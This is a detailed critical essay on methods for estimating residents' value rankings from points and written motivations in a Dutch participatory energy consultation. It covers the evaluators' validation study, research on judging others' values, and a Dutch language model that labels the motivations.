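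Because the threshold is a fixed number of annotations, a value reaches it more easily for options that people wrote a lot about. Self-determination gets a one for option 1, where it makes up only 6% of the annotations of the five values (35 of 604), but a zero for option 6, where it makes up 10% (16 of 155). Very different counts can also get the same result. Leadership gets a one for option 1 with 349 annotations, and so does self-determination for option 5 with exactly 20.

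An invented resident, Fenna, illustrates how the methods use the matrix. She gives 60 points to option 1 because she thinks somebody has to take charge, a motivation the annotators label as leadership. She gives the other 40 to option 2 because she thinks residents should decide for themselves, which the annotators label as self-determination. Most readers would probably conclude that she cares about both values, perhaps slightly more about leadership.

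### Method C: points only

Method C uses only the choices and assumes that they fully match the person's values. The score of a value is the total number of points that the person gave to options for which the value is relevant:

U(v) = Σₒ VO(v, o) × c(o)

VO(v, o) is the entry in the matrix for value v and option o, and c(o) is the number of points for option o. The method then ranks the values by score. In an example from Liscio and colleagues, a participant gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Leadership is relevant to the first three, so it scores 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. The full ranking is cost-effectiveness (100), cooperation (80), nature (70), leadership (60) and self-determination (30).

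Fenna's ranking is an uninformative five-way tie, because all five values are relevant to both of her options and each scores 60 + 40 = 100. The same happens to anyone who gives all their points to options 1 and 2. At least 50 participants did so, since 32 gave all 100 points to option 1 and 18 gave all 100 to option 2.

In method C, points for options 1 and 2 raise every value equally, so only points for options 3 to 6 affect the order. Options 1 and 2 received 55 of the 100 points on average, so the method does not use more than half of the points to rank values. It also leaves out the contrast between a municipality that takes the lead and residents who do it themselves, which seems to be the best evidence in the points about leadership and self-determination.

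Cost-effectiveness always comes first or joint first. It is relevant to every option, so it receives all 100 points however a person divides them, and no other value can score more than 100. Liscio and colleagues point this out themselves. A stricter threshold would not easily solve the problem, because even the smallest count for cost-effectiveness is 58.

The matrix also settles other comparisons in advance. Cooperation is relevant to every option for which leadership is relevant, and to option 6 as well, so leadership can never score higher than cooperation, even for a resident who gives everything to "The municipality takes the lead". Likewise, self-determination can never score higher than nature. Together with the four comparisons that involve cost-effectiveness, six of the ten pairs of values can go only one way or end in a tie, whatever the person chooses.

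One annotation can make a large difference. If the annotators had found self-determination in 19 motivations for storage instead of 20, it would be relevant only to options 1 and 2, like every other value. Method C would then put it last or joint last for all 1,376 participants.

### Methods M and TB: counting mentions and breaking ties

Method M ignores the points and counts how many of a person's motivations mention each value. Fenna mentions leadership and self-determination once each and the other three values never, so M ranks those two joint first and the other three joint last. This is much closer to what she wrote than method C's ranking, but it doesn't reflect that she gave more points to the municipality.

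A value can score at most six, one for each option, and most people's scores are far lower, so M produces many ties. For the 500 participants who wrote nothing, it ties all five values. M also gives every motivation the same weight, however many points the option received. If someone gives 90 points to option 1, citing leadership, and 5 points each to options 4 and 6, mentioning the landscape, leadership scores one and nature scores two. M then ranks nature first, although its two options received only a tenth of the points.

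Method TB (for "tie breakers") starts from an existing ranking, such as the one from method C, and reorders only tied values. If the person mentions only one of two tied values in their motivations, that value moves ahead. If they mention both or neither, the tie remains. Liscio and colleagues give the example of a participant who divides the points as 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0. Method C gives cost-effectiveness 100, nature 90, leadership and cooperation 80 each, and self-determination 70. If the participant mentions cooperation in a motivation but never mentions leadership, TB ranks cooperation third and leadership fourth.

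TB does not count mentions, so a value that appears in four motivations stays tied with a value that appears in only one. It also only reorders tied values. If method C puts a value that the person never mentions one point ahead of a value that they mention every time, TB keeps that order. This second limit makes no difference for Fenna, because all her values are tied. TB moves leadership and self-determination to the top and produces the same ranking as M.

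### Method MC: motivations override choices

Method MC deals with conflicts between the ranking and the motivations. Suppose method C ranks cost-effectiveness above cooperation for a resident, but the resident mentions only cooperation when explaining why they gave points to storage (option 5). Following Scheffler's view that people treat what they value as a reason, MC counts cost-effectiveness as irrelevant to this resident's support for storage. It changes the 1 for cost-effectiveness and option 5 to a 0 in the resident's own copy of the matrix. After doing this for every conflict, it recalculates the scores with method C's formula.

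MC leaves Fenna's ranking from method C unchanged. It changes a ranking only when a mentioned value ranks strictly below another value, and no value in hers does.

Liscio and colleagues describe MC in two conflicting ways. In their text, a value loses its one if it ranks above a mentioned value and the person does not mention it in any motivation. Their pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the program, omits the second condition, so every value that ranks above a mentioned value loses its one, even if the person mentions it in another motivation or the same one. The 2022 paper has the same discrepancy.

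The difference can be large. A hypothetical resident, Jelle, gives 60 points to option 1 and writes that the municipality should take the lead because that saves money. The annotators label this motivation as leadership and cost-effectiveness. He gives 40 points to option 4 and writes nothing about it.

| Scores for Jelle | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
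|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method C | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| MC according to the text | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| MC according to the pseudocode | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Cost-effectiveness and nature both start above leadership. Under the version in the text, only nature loses its 1 for option 1, because Jelle never mentioned it. Under the pseudocode, cost-effectiveness also loses its 1, even though Jelle gave it as a reason for that option. Cost-effectiveness then falls below cooperation and self-determination, which he never mentioned. The Kemeny distance between the two rankings is 7, out of a maximum of 20.

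The version in the text is more sensible, but the published results may come from either version. Finding out would require checking the Python code for the five methods, which Liscio and colleagues made public in 2023.

In both versions, MC also penalises an unmentioned value only if it was ahead of a mentioned one. An unmentioned value that was level or behind keeps its score, and can end up above one that used to be well ahead of it. Jelle doesn't mention nature, cooperation or self-determination, yet nature drops from joint first to last while the other two keep their scores. Nothing in Jelle's answers seems to justify this difference.

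### Method MO: conflicts between motivations

Method MO corrects contradictions between a person's motivations for different options. For example, Fenna gives leadership as her only reason for option 1 and self-determination as her only reason for option 2. The matrix marks both values as relevant to both options, so her first motivation puts leadership above self-determination and her second puts self-determination above leadership.

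To remove it, MO assumes that each value was relevant only to the option for which she mentioned it. It sets the entries for self-determination in option 1 and leadership in option 2 to zero. Leadership now gets only the 60 points from option 1, and self-determination only the 40 from option 2. Cost-effectiveness, nature and cooperation still get all 100.

Fenna's ranking therefore has the three values she never mentioned joint first, followed by leadership and then self-determination. Each correction is plausible by itself, since Fenna probably did not support option 1 for the sake of self-determination. But MO corrects only the values that a person mentions, so it can't lower the others, even if they were also irrelevant to the person's choices. This probably helps explain why MO, when used on its own, agreed with outside readers slightly less often than method C did.

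MO also requires that each of the two motivations mention a value the other omits. If Fenna had explained option 2 with both leadership and self-determination, her motivation for option 1 would still have omitted self-determination. But her motivation for option 2 would have included every value she mentioned for option 1, so MO would change nothing.

### Combining the methods

Liscio and colleagues also apply three of the methods in sequence, first MO, then MC, then TB. MC and TB each start from the previous method's ranking, and MC also uses the matrix as changed by MO.

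For Fenna, MO gives the scores above, with 60 for leadership, 40 for self-determination, and 100 each for cost-effectiveness, nature and cooperation. This ranking conflicts with her motivations. She mentions leadership as her reason for option 1, but the three values with 100 points rank above it, so MC removes their 1s for that option. They also rank above self-determination, her reason for option 2, so MC removes their 1s there too. This leaves the three values with no points. TB changes nothing, because Fenna mentions none of the values that are still tied.

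| Method | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | All tied |
| M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Leadership = self-determination > the rest |
| C, then TB | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Leadership = self-determination > the rest |
| C, then MC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | All tied |
| MO | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 | The rest > leadership > self-determination |
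| MO, MC, TB | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 | Leadership > self-determination > the rest |

The combined ranking is the only one in the table that matches the natural reading of Fenna's answers. Her motivations determine which values rank highest, and her points put leadership ahead of self-determination, which M cannot do. This order depends on the assumption that her reason for an option with 60 points matters more to her than her reason for one with 40. That is plausible, but she may have given the 60 points simply because she thought the municipality would get more done.

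MC alone had no effect on Fenna's five-way tie. It worked after MO only because MO had wrongly pushed the two values she mentioned to the bottom, which created the conflict that MC then resolved.

The order of the steps therefore affects the ranking. If MC comes first, there are only ties, so it changes nothing. MO then demotes leadership and self-determination, and TB cannot raise them again because they are no longer tied with the other values. The two values Fenna wrote about would end up in the last two places. The Kemeny distance between the rankings from the two sequences is 12.

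When explaining their choice of order in 2022, Siebert and colleagues wrote that they start with MC, although the sequence they had just given starts with MO. In the later paper, Liscio and colleagues tried both orders and kept MO first because that order's results were consistently closer to outside readers' judgements. This is a reasonable practical justification, but it does not explain in principle why one kind of conflict should come first.

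### What a table of ones and zeros leaves out

Many of the problems with method C come from the matrix rather than from the use of choices itself. The annotators found leadership in 349 motivations for option 1 and self-determination in 35, but the matrix records a 1 for each.

A matrix with fractions would keep the difference. Suppose each cell contains the value's share of the annotations for that option, so leadership gets 349/604 = 0.58 for option 1 and 40/590 = 0.07 for option 2. Fenna's score for leadership is then 60 × 0.58 + 40 × 0.07, or about 37. Self-determination scores 24, cooperation 17, cost-effectiveness 15 and nature 7. Her points alone now put leadership first and self-determination second.

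This would still leave a need for motivations, because the fractions describe why participants in general supported each option. Fenna would get the same ranking even if her real reason for choosing option 1 had been to save money. But it does mean that choices can reveal more than method C captures. When a method that uses motivations does better than C, part of the improvement may come from making up for a crude matrix.

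Siebert and colleagues had already recommended looking beyond a binary matrix. Liscio and colleagues suggest a matrix that compares every value with every other value. This would also allow circular preferences, such as nature above cost, cost above cooperation and cooperation above nature.

The matrix and the annotations also do not distinguish between values that support an option and values that count against it. Liscio and colleagues write that the annotators recorded values only when they supported the choice, but examples in the consultation report suggest otherwise. The report's examples of landscape as a value under option 6 include the remark that "our municipality is far too beautiful for this", and its examples of cost-effectiveness under option 5 include a complaint that storage is too expensive and would take too long to pay for itself. Kaptein confirms that the analysis did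 not record whether a mention was positive or negative, and calls this the most important thing to improve.

Participants could write a motivation only for an option they had given points. Kaptein reports that some therefore gave an option a few points just so they could criticise it. Participants also could not choose none of the options, and several who doubted the need for sustainable energy complained about this. Method C treats all these points as support for the options.

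Objections harm some methods more than others. Method M correctly counts the remark about the beautiful municipality as a mention of nature and landscape, because someone who rejects a plan for the sake of the landscape evidently values it. But objections distort the matrix. At least some of the 47 mentions of nature for option 6 come from people who thought the option would damage nature, yet these mentions help give nature a one for that option. A resident who wants Súdwest-Fryslân to supply the whole country with energy and gives option 6 all 100 points then gets a score of 100 for nature, even though she may well have decided that the turbines are worth the damage to the view.

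Liscio and colleagues propose recording whether an option promotes or demotes a value. If the cell for nature and option 6 were −1, this resident's score for nature would be −100, and nature would come last. That could also be wrong, since she may believe that clean energy protects nature. Residents disagree about whether the option promotes or demotes nature, so no single sign would be right for all of them. A matrix with negative numbers would therefore need to be tailored to the individual even more than one without them.

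### Other starting matrices

Liscio and colleagues list four alternatives to deriving the initial matrix from all participants' annotations: the results of another consultation, participants' own reports of their values, an estimate by policy-makers, and separate matrices for demographic groups. They have not tested any of these.

Each alternative has a drawback. If participants report their values at the start, the ranking will fit them better, but researchers can no longer use those reports as an independent check. If policy-makers make the estimates, residents' rankings could reflect the municipality's own view of its plans. Some groups may be too small for a separate matrix. Participants under 25 gave option 6 about 13 points, compared with 5 among all participants, so they might well need their own matrix. But only 46 of them took part, and with a threshold of 20 annotations, most of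 their cells would probably be zero.

The starting matrix has a lasting influence because MC and MO only turn ones into zeros. On average, the combined method reduces the number of ones from 21 to 15.71. Liscio and colleagues warn that if the initial matrix has fewer ones, or if a municipality applies the methods to the same people over several rounds, the matrix might become nearly empty or the latest round might override what people said before.

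The methods also cannot add a one that is missing. Suppose a resident gives all 100 points to option 4 because she wants the government to take charge of where the turbines go. The annotators record leadership, which has a zero for option 4. Method C gives 100 points each to cost-effectiveness and nature and none to leadership. MC detects the conflict and removes the ones for cost-effectiveness and nature, but it does not give leadership the points, so all five values end up with zero points. Only TB, the last step, puts leadership first, and the other four values remain tied.

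## Outside readers as judges of the rankings

Anyone who reads the two motivations of Fenna, the invented resident, can see that method MO's ranking does not fit her. Siebert and colleagues used this kind of judgement to test the estimation methods. They asked two evaluators to read the choices and motivations of participants in the Dutch consultation and judge which values mattered more to each participant. Then they counted how often each method's answer matched the evaluators' judgements.

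### The two-reader study

Both evaluators already knew about values and about this consultation, but the researchers did not describe the estimation methods to them. For each participant, the evaluators saw how the person had divided the points and the motivations they gave, but none of the estimated rankings. They then compared up to four pairs of values, such as leadership and cooperation. For each pair, they could answer that one value ranked higher, that the two ranked equally, or that they did not know.

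The researchers drew the pairs at random from those that the methods ranked differently. For Fenna, leadership and cooperation would qualify, because method C ties them while method M ranks leadership higher. Cost-effectiveness and nature would not, because every method ties them.

The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them (27%). The other 766 answers included 269 comparisons that both evaluators had answered. They agreed on 122 of these (45%), with a kappa of 0.247.

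These figures also suggest that the two readers used the answers differently. An agreement of 45% and a kappa of 0.247 imply chance agreement of about 27%. If both readers had used the three remaining answers in the same proportions, chance agreement would have been at least a third. One reader may, for example, have called values equal much more often than the other.

Liscio and colleagues report how often each method matched each reader's answers, and how often it matched the 122 answers on which the readers agreed. Liscio's doctoral thesis, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), gives the same scores. The last column converts the percentages for agreed answers into numbers of comparisons.

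| Method | Matches with reader 1 | Matches with reader 2 | Matches with agreed answers | Number out of 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (points only) | 23% | 29.4% | 27% | 33 |
| M (counting mentions) | 60% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 84 |
| C, then TB | 38.7% | 36.9% | 44.3% | 54 |
| C, then MC | 55% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 73 |
| MO | 21.3% | 27.6% | 22.1% | 27 |
| MO, MC, TB (combined) | 63% | 50.9% | 71.3% | 87 |

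The combined method matched the agreed answers 87 times and method C matched them 33 times, a ratio of 2.64. Siebert and colleagues reported this ratio as 3.31 in the 2022 paper, with the same numbers of comparisons and the same kappa. The later paper does not mention the change.

The combined method's lead over method C is too large to be chance in 122 comparisons, but its lead over method M could be. It matched only three more answers than method M, which counts mentions. Even if those three were the only answers that one method matched and the other didn't, a sign test would give p = 0.25, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. The combined method also had an advantage, because Liscio and colleagues chose the order of its steps by agreement with the readers. They describe the two methods' performance as similar, which they expected because the combined method gives priority to motivations.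 They call for experiments with other data. On this evidence, a council that wanted rankings like those of the two readers could ignore the points and match the readers almost as often.

### Contested pairs and agreed answers

Pairs on which all the methods agree cannot show which method is better, so leaving them out was efficient. But leaving them out also makes the differences between methods look larger than they would across all pairs. The invented figures below compare two methods on 100 pairs.

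| | Pairs | Combined method matches reader | Method C matches reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods give the same answer | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| The methods give different answers | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| All pairs | 100 | 73 | 55 |

The combined method does 2.8 times as well as method C on the contested pairs, but only 1.3 times as well on all pairs. So the real ratio of 2.64 does not mean that the combined method's rankings are 2.64 times as accurate, even if we accept the readers as the standard.

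The way the pairs were selected strongly affects the scores. Picking one of the three answers at random would match about 41 of the 122 agreed answers. Method C matched 33 and method MO matched 27. It would be surprising if a ranking computed from people's own choices did worse than guessing in general, but it can easily do worse on pairs chosen because the methods disagree. Method C scores badly on those pairs if the readers usually side with the other methods.

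The scoring also counts a tie as a full miss, the same as a reversed order, whereas the Kemeny distance counts it as half a reversal. Method C produces many ties, and breaking them with the motivations raises its score from 33 to 54. TB changes only ties, so at least 21 of method C's 89 misses were pairs it had tied, not put in the wrong order. Some of the combined method's advantage therefore comes from leaving fewer ties.

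The methods produced a ranking even in the 281 cases where a reader answered "I do not know". The scoring excluded these cases, so it did not penalize a method for ranking two values when a reader saw no basis for doing so. A council that received the rankings would not know which comparisons these were.

Liscio and colleagues restricted most of their analysis to answers both readers agreed on, to reduce the effect of individual biases. This works for biases that only one reader has. If both readers share a bias, such as a tendency to take whatever a resident writes at face value, they will agree because of it, and their answer stays in the analysis. The restriction probably also selects easier cases, in which the text clearly favours one value. The combined method matched 63% of one reader's answers and 51% of the other's, but 71% of the agreed ones. Method M's score rose similarly, while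 method C's did not.

For the same reason, the scores on agreed answers overstate how well a method could reproduce a typical reader's judgement. The two readers gave 538 answers on the 269 comparisons they shared, agreeing on 122 comparisons and disagreeing on 147. A method could match both readers when they agreed but only one when they disagreed, so it could match at most 391 answers, or 73%.

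The combined method did rather well, matching each reader more often than the readers matched each other, although the percentages do not cover exactly the same comparisons. This is probably because both readers relied heavily on which values a resident mentioned, but each also considered things that the other did not.

### What "human intuition" means here

Siebert and colleagues conclude that the methods that did well are "in line with human intuition". That intuition came from two people who already knew the consultation and the theory of values. The people who wrote the motivations might read them differently, and so might other residents of Súdwest-Fryslân.

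The more serious problem is that the readers and the methods used the same evidence. A reader who has to decide whether Fenna cares more about leadership or cooperation will look for both in her text, as method M does, find only leadership, and choose leadership. If she mentioned leadership only because the option's title suggested it, the reader and the method will both be wrong, and their agreement will count as a success in the test.

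The test can check whether a mechanical count of labels leads to the same conclusion as reading the full text. The two could have differed, because a reader can notice emphasis, irony or an objection, none of which the labels record. The test cannot check the assumption that a mentioned value matters more to a person than an unmentioned one, because the readers had little other evidence and probably made the same assumption.

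The readers could also see the points and could have sided with method C, but they mostly did not. This is evidence of how people weigh points against motivations. Using the motivations did not always help, since method MO scored lower than the points alone. The study gives good reason to prefer some methods to others if the aim is to imitate an informed reader.

The implications are less clear for a council that wants to know what its residents value. In the rankings averaged over participants, method M places leadership first, followed by cost-effectiveness and nature. The combined method places cost-effectiveness and nature at the top, and leadership among the three lower values. A council would draw quite different conclusions from these two rankings, yet the readers agreed with the two methods almost equally often.

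Liscio and colleagues state their result more accurately in the conclusion than in the abstract. In the abstract, they write that dealing with inconsistencies "improves the estimation of an individual's value preferences". In the conclusion, they add that they measured the improvement by similarity to the evaluators' own estimates.

There is still a reasonable case for using readers. The researchers imagine a system that shows people their estimated rankings, and they expect rankings that mirror human intuition to give participants "meaningful feedback". For that purpose, a ranking only has to be a plausible first guess. A ranking that strikes an informed reader as absurd would probably strike the resident as absurd too, so agreement with readers is a sensible minimum requirement before asking residents for their time.

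### Are the rankings tailored to individuals?

Liscio and colleagues also claim that their best methods produce "individually tailored" value preferences. They measured this by how far a method moves the five values from their positions in method C's ranking. Suppose method C gives A > B > C > D > E and another method gives B > C > A > D > E. A moves two positions and B and C move one each, for a total of four.

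By this measure, TB and MO barely changed the rankings, while MC and the combined method changed them considerably. The researchers could not apply the measure to method M in the same way, because M does not start from method C's ranking. They infer that MC and the combined method tailor rankings to individuals, because the changes were large and agreement with readers was good.

However, a random ranking also moves a long way. If we shuffle five strictly ranked values, the top value is equally likely to end up in any position, so it moves (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/5 = 2 positions on average, as does the bottom value. The second and fourth values each move 1.4 positions on average, and the middle one moves 1.2. The average total is 8 positions, out of a maximum of 12. A method that ignored the participant and ranked the values at random would therefore seem highly tailored.

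Ties make the measure even less informative. Liscio and colleagues give tied values the highest position they share, so when method C ties all of Fenna's values, each is in position 1. Any strict ranking then places them in positions 1 to 5 and moves them by a total of 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, whether it describes her perfectly or is exactly backwards.

A method could also score highly by giving everyone the same ranking. Method C's average order is cost-effectiveness, nature, cooperation, self-determination and leadership, with no significant difference between the last two. A method that assigned everyone the reverse order would move the values a total of 12 positions for anyone with that ranking, even though it would not distinguish between participants.

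The changes to the value-option matrix are slightly better evidence. The number of ones drops from 21 to an average of 15.71, with a standard deviation of 3.74, so the combined method removes more ones for some people than for others. But its fixed rules would also remove ones if somebody accidentally attached each resident's motivations to another resident's points. The number of deletions therefore shows how much the motivations changed the matrix, but not whether those changes were correct.

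Only the agreement with readers, which concerned particular people, could then show that the rankings are tailored to individuals. But the rankings were not compared with a baseline that gives all participants the same ranking. The readers knew the consultation, and when a motivation was unclear, they may have answered based on what residents typically care about. That shared ranking would match such answers without containing any information about the individual.

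A simple check would be to score each participant's answers against the ranking of another participant chosen at random. If the combined method's score fell from 71% to, say, 40%, most of its success would depend on having the right person's data. If it fell only to 65%, the rankings would mostly reflect what participants have in common. The two readers' existing answers would be enough for this check.

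### How well people judge each other's values

Psychologists have tested outside judges against what people say about themselves, a standard the Dutch study did not have. In a typical study, one person fills in a questionnaire about their own values, and someone who knows them fills in the same questionnaire about them. The correlation between the two sets of scores across many such pairs is called self-other agreement. For hedonism, it is high if the people who consider pleasure unusually important are also the ones whose friends describe them that way.

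Agreement may be low for several reasons. Dobewall (2013), in *Human values and subjective well-being*, cites researchers who argue that values are too private or too subjective for others to judge. Values concern motivation, so an observer has to infer them from what a person does. This is difficult because one behaviour can express several values, as with the solar panels, and one value can lead to many behaviours. However, a rival theory of personality predicts that values are easier to observe than basic traits because they are habits of thought formed through contact with the environment.

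Values were about as easy to judge as traits. Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, found a median self-other correlation of 0.47 for four broad groups of Schwartz's values and 0.50 for six groups of values specific to the culture they studied. The median for the Big Five, the standard set of broad personality traits, was 0.51. They concluded that people can judge the values of those they know well with "remarkable accuracy".

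Agreement is lower for narrower values. Skimina and Cieciuch (2018), in *Value structure and priorities*, studied 422 people in Poland, nearly all in pairs who described themselves and each other. Most were friends, spouses or romantic partners. Correlations for the four broad groups ranged from 0.44 to 0.56, much as in the earlier study. Those for the 19 narrower values ranged from 0.17 for face (public image) to 0.53 for hedonism, with a mean of 0.35. Lee and colleagues (2009) had found a mean of 0.29 for the ten basic values.

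The values in the Dutch consultation are closer to the narrow kind. Among the 19 values, the nearest equivalent to nature is concern for nature (correlation 0.36), and the nearest to self-determination is independence of action (0.31). If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.35 means that close acquaintances' ratings put two people in the same order as their self-ratings about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

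Part of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires, which measure each value with only two or three items. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. For hedonism, the reliabilities were 0.65 for self-ratings and 0.71 for ratings by others, so the corrected correlation is 0.53/√(0.65 × 0.71) = 0.78. Dobewall and colleagues found median correlations above 0.65 for both values and traits after this correction. The corrected correlations are a better guide to how much people know about each other, but an actual set of ratings still contains measurement error, so the uncorrected correlations better indicate how far we can trust it.

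When an outside judge disagrees with a person's self-rating, the judge may be right, since people may describe themselves too favourably. In the Polish study, people rated wealth and power as less important to themselves than their partners in the study judged them to be. Concern for nature, however, ranked higher in self-ratings than in ratings by others, where it came last of the 19 values. People may exaggerate how much they care about nature, or those close to them may have few occasions to notice it. Either explanation would matter for an energy consultation, in which nature is one of the main values.

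The Polish results also show that outside judges can be right about a group's values without knowing much about its individual members. When Skimina and Cieciuch averaged the ratings over all participants, the ranking of the 19 values from others' ratings correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from self-ratings. The five most important and five least important values were the same in both rankings, but mean agreement about individuals was only 0.35. A method that gets the average ranking right may therefore still be poor at telling one person from another.

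### Judging strangers

Nearly everyone in these studies judged a person they knew well, but the Dutch evaluators had only a resident's points and a few sentences. Research on strangers has mostly concerned personality traits, so it bears on values only indirectly. *Personality Judgment at Zero Acquaintance* found that strangers' ratings agreed less with self-ratings than did ratings by people who knew each other better, for every Big Five trait except extraversion.

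Strangers also showed more assumed similarity, the tendency to assume that others resemble oneself, at least in neuroticism and agreeableness. In the Polish study this tendency was weak. People's ratings of their own values and of the other person's correlated at 0.22 at most, which roughly matched how similar the two actually were. A reader who knows little about a resident may fill the gaps with their own priorities. For instance, if both Dutch evaluators cared about the landscape, they might agree that a resident did too.

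Reading people's reasons may not have given the Dutch evaluators an advantage over ordinary strangers. *Information quality in personality judgment* reports an experiment in which researchers put 344 students who did not know each other into small groups. Some told their group three things that were very important to them in life, and others told theirs three facts that set them apart from other people. People believed that information about values was more relevant to personality, but it gave no clear overall advantage in accuracy. Hearing what matters to someone may still help more with judging their values than with judging their traits, but the experiment did not test this.

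People may also overestimate how visible values are. Skimina and Cieciuch cite a 2016 study by McDonald and Letzring, in which participants rated values as more visible than traits but judged individual trait items more accurately. So if a resident's values seem obvious from a motivation, that is weak evidence that the reader has judged them correctly.

### Better readers, or the residents themselves

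Liscio and colleagues acknowledge most of the problem, writing that relying on outsiders both to label the motivations and to evaluate the rankings limits the validity of their results because both tasks are subjective. They propose using a more diverse sample of annotators, having annotators try to answer as somebody else would ("vicarious" annotation), and consulting the participants themselves.

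A larger and more diverse group of readers would show whether the results depend on two particular people. Researchers could also report how divided the readers were about each resident, instead of discarding the comparisons on which they disagreed. But if a resident wrote only one sentence, about costs, a hundred readers would learn no more from it about her view of cooperation than two did. Their judgments might agree more closely on average without being more accurate.

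Vicarious annotation seems close to what the evaluators were already doing, which was judging how the values should rank for the participant. It might help if it made evaluators think about who the participant is and what she might have left out. It could also encourage stereotypes, such as assuming that a farmer must care about the landscape.

Liscio and colleagues consider consulting participants the most effective remedy, and Siebert and colleagues had already suggested it in 2022. The consultation had closed by the time they evaluated their methods, so they used outside readers instead. They envisage software that would show participants which of two values seems more important to them and let them say whether that is correct. Participants might also adjust their estimated rankings directly. In his thesis, Liscio goes further and argues that people have to take an active part because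 their value preferences are too implicit for AI methods to infer reliably alone.

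## Software as the reader: labelling errors and follow-up questions

The rankings that the two outside readers judged depended on labels that annotators had added to the motivations by hand. Hand labelling is too slow for the kind of consultation Liscio and colleagues have in mind, which responds to participants while it is still open. So they trained a language model to find the values in a motivation, and tested a way of choosing which participants should check its labels.

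### Training a model to label motivations

The model, RobBERT, is a Dutch language model related to BERT. Such models are adapted to a task by training them on labelled examples. RobBERT labels each motivation yes or no for each of the five values, and all five labels can be no. Liscio and colleagues also translated the motivations into English and tried two English models, RoBERTa and XLNet. These did about as well as RobBERT, so the researchers kept the original Dutch.

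RobBERT reached a micro F1 score of 0.64 on motivations it had not seen in training. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds). "Micro" means the score pools the decisions on all five values, so common values count for more. If precision and recall were both 0.64, the model would find about 1,343 of the 2,098 mentions of the five values, miss about 755, and add about the same number that the annotators had not recorded.

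Liscio and colleagues note that models do slightly better on similar tasks, and suspect that their dataset was too small. Disagreements among the annotators probably also limited the score, because the model had to learn from labels that depended partly on who assigned them. The choice of annotator can make a large difference. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) describes a dataset in which a separate team labelled the texts in each language, following the same guidelines. The teams found a value in 30% of the French and English sentences but in 86% of the Hebrew ones. Differences between the texts may explain some of this gap, but a model trained on one team's labels will learn that team's habits along with the values.

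### From wrong labels to wrong rankings

One wrong label can change a ranking considerably when a person has written little. The combined method ranks Fenna's values as leadership, then self-determination, then the other three tied. If the model misses leadership in her first motivation, self-determination comes first and the other four values tie. This ranking is at a Kemeny distance of 5 from the original. If the model finds leadership but wrongly adds cost-effectiveness to the same motivation, those two values tie for first, self-determination follows, and nature and cooperation tie for last. This ranking is also at a distance of 5 from the original.

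The average distance between the combined method's rankings from predicted labels and its rankings from the annotators' labels was 1.88, slightly less than the effect of swapping two neighbouring values. The standard deviation was 2.88. Because a distance cannot be negative, this suggests that many rankings hardly changed while some changed a lot. For example, if every affected ranking moved by 5, an average of 1.88 would mean that about 38% of participants had a wrong ranking.

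The error for new text is probably larger. As Liscio and colleagues describe the calculation, they trained a model on all the motivations and then had it label the same motivations, so the correct labels were already in its training data. The figure also includes only the errors that the software adds, not those in the annotators' own labels.

### Asking the people whose rankings conflict most

Participants could correct such errors themselves, but many will not want to answer follow-up questions. Liscio and colleagues wanted to begin with the people whose answers would help most. Their "disambiguation strategy" borrows from active learning, in which a rule selects the examples that people should label next. It works as follows:

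1. Train the model on the motivations that have labels so far.
2. Use it to label everyone else's motivations.
3. For each of these other participants, compute one ranking from the points alone (method C) and one from the predicted labels alone (method M).
4. Take the participants with the largest Kemeny distance between the two rankings, and ask them whether the labels on their motivations are right.
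5. Add the corrected labels to the training data and start again.

The largest conflicts may come from the software's worst misreadings. If the labels are right, the conflict is real, and the participant can reconsider, divide the points differently or add a motivation.

Liscio and colleagues tested the strategy without involving the participants. They hid the annotators' labels and revealed a person's labels when the strategy selected that person. They started with the labels for 10% of the available participants and added 39 people, about 5%, in each round. They compared the strategy with selecting 39 people at random and with uncertainty sampling, which selects the 145 motivations whose labels the model predicts with the least confidence, regardless of who wrote them.

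In this simulation, everybody replies with the annotators' labels. Real participants might ignore the question, disagree with the annotators or change their minds about the policy. The experiment could therefore test only whether the order of asking people helps to train the model.

The choice of strategy made no significant difference. Under all three strategies the model improved quickly, and its F1 score approached that of the fully trained model once it had learned from about 30% of the motivations. At about 15% of the motivations, uncertainty sampling gave slightly worse rankings than the other two, but Liscio and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a conclusion.

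They also chose an odd standard for the rankings, measuring how far each was from the one the fully trained model would produce rather than from the one based on the annotators' labels. A strategy could therefore score well by reproducing the full model's mistakes.

### Why the strategy did no better than random selection

Liscio and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the rankings improve mainly when the labels do, and with so little data no strategy improved the labels faster than the others. The other is that the distance between the two rankings may be a poor guide to whom to ask. Even with the annotators' labels, the points-only and text-only rankings were 8.0 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a large distance is normal and doesn't necessarily mean that the software mislabelled anything.

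Some of this conflict comes from the value-option matrix. Method C can never rank leadership above cooperation, so a resident who writes only about leadership will always get two different rankings, however accurately the model labels what she wrote. Asking her whether "leadership" is the right label won't resolve the conflict, because she will say yes.

Ties add to the problem. The table compares three invented residents whose points give a strict ranking.

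| Resident's motivations | Distance between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Mention none of the five values | 10 |
| Mention one value, which the points also rank first | 6 |
| Rank all five values, with two neighbouring pairs in the opposite order from the points | 4 |

Only the third resident has contradicted herself, yet she would be contacted last under the strategy. The second resident's distance comes entirely from the six pairs of values she did not mention.

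The disambiguation strategy selected people who had written fewer motivations than average, so each round gave the model less text to learn from than a round of random selection did. Since the two strategies did about equally well with the same amount of text, the disambiguation strategy must have needed more people. This makes it slightly worse than random selection for a council that wants to contact as few residents as possible, although each resident would have less to check.

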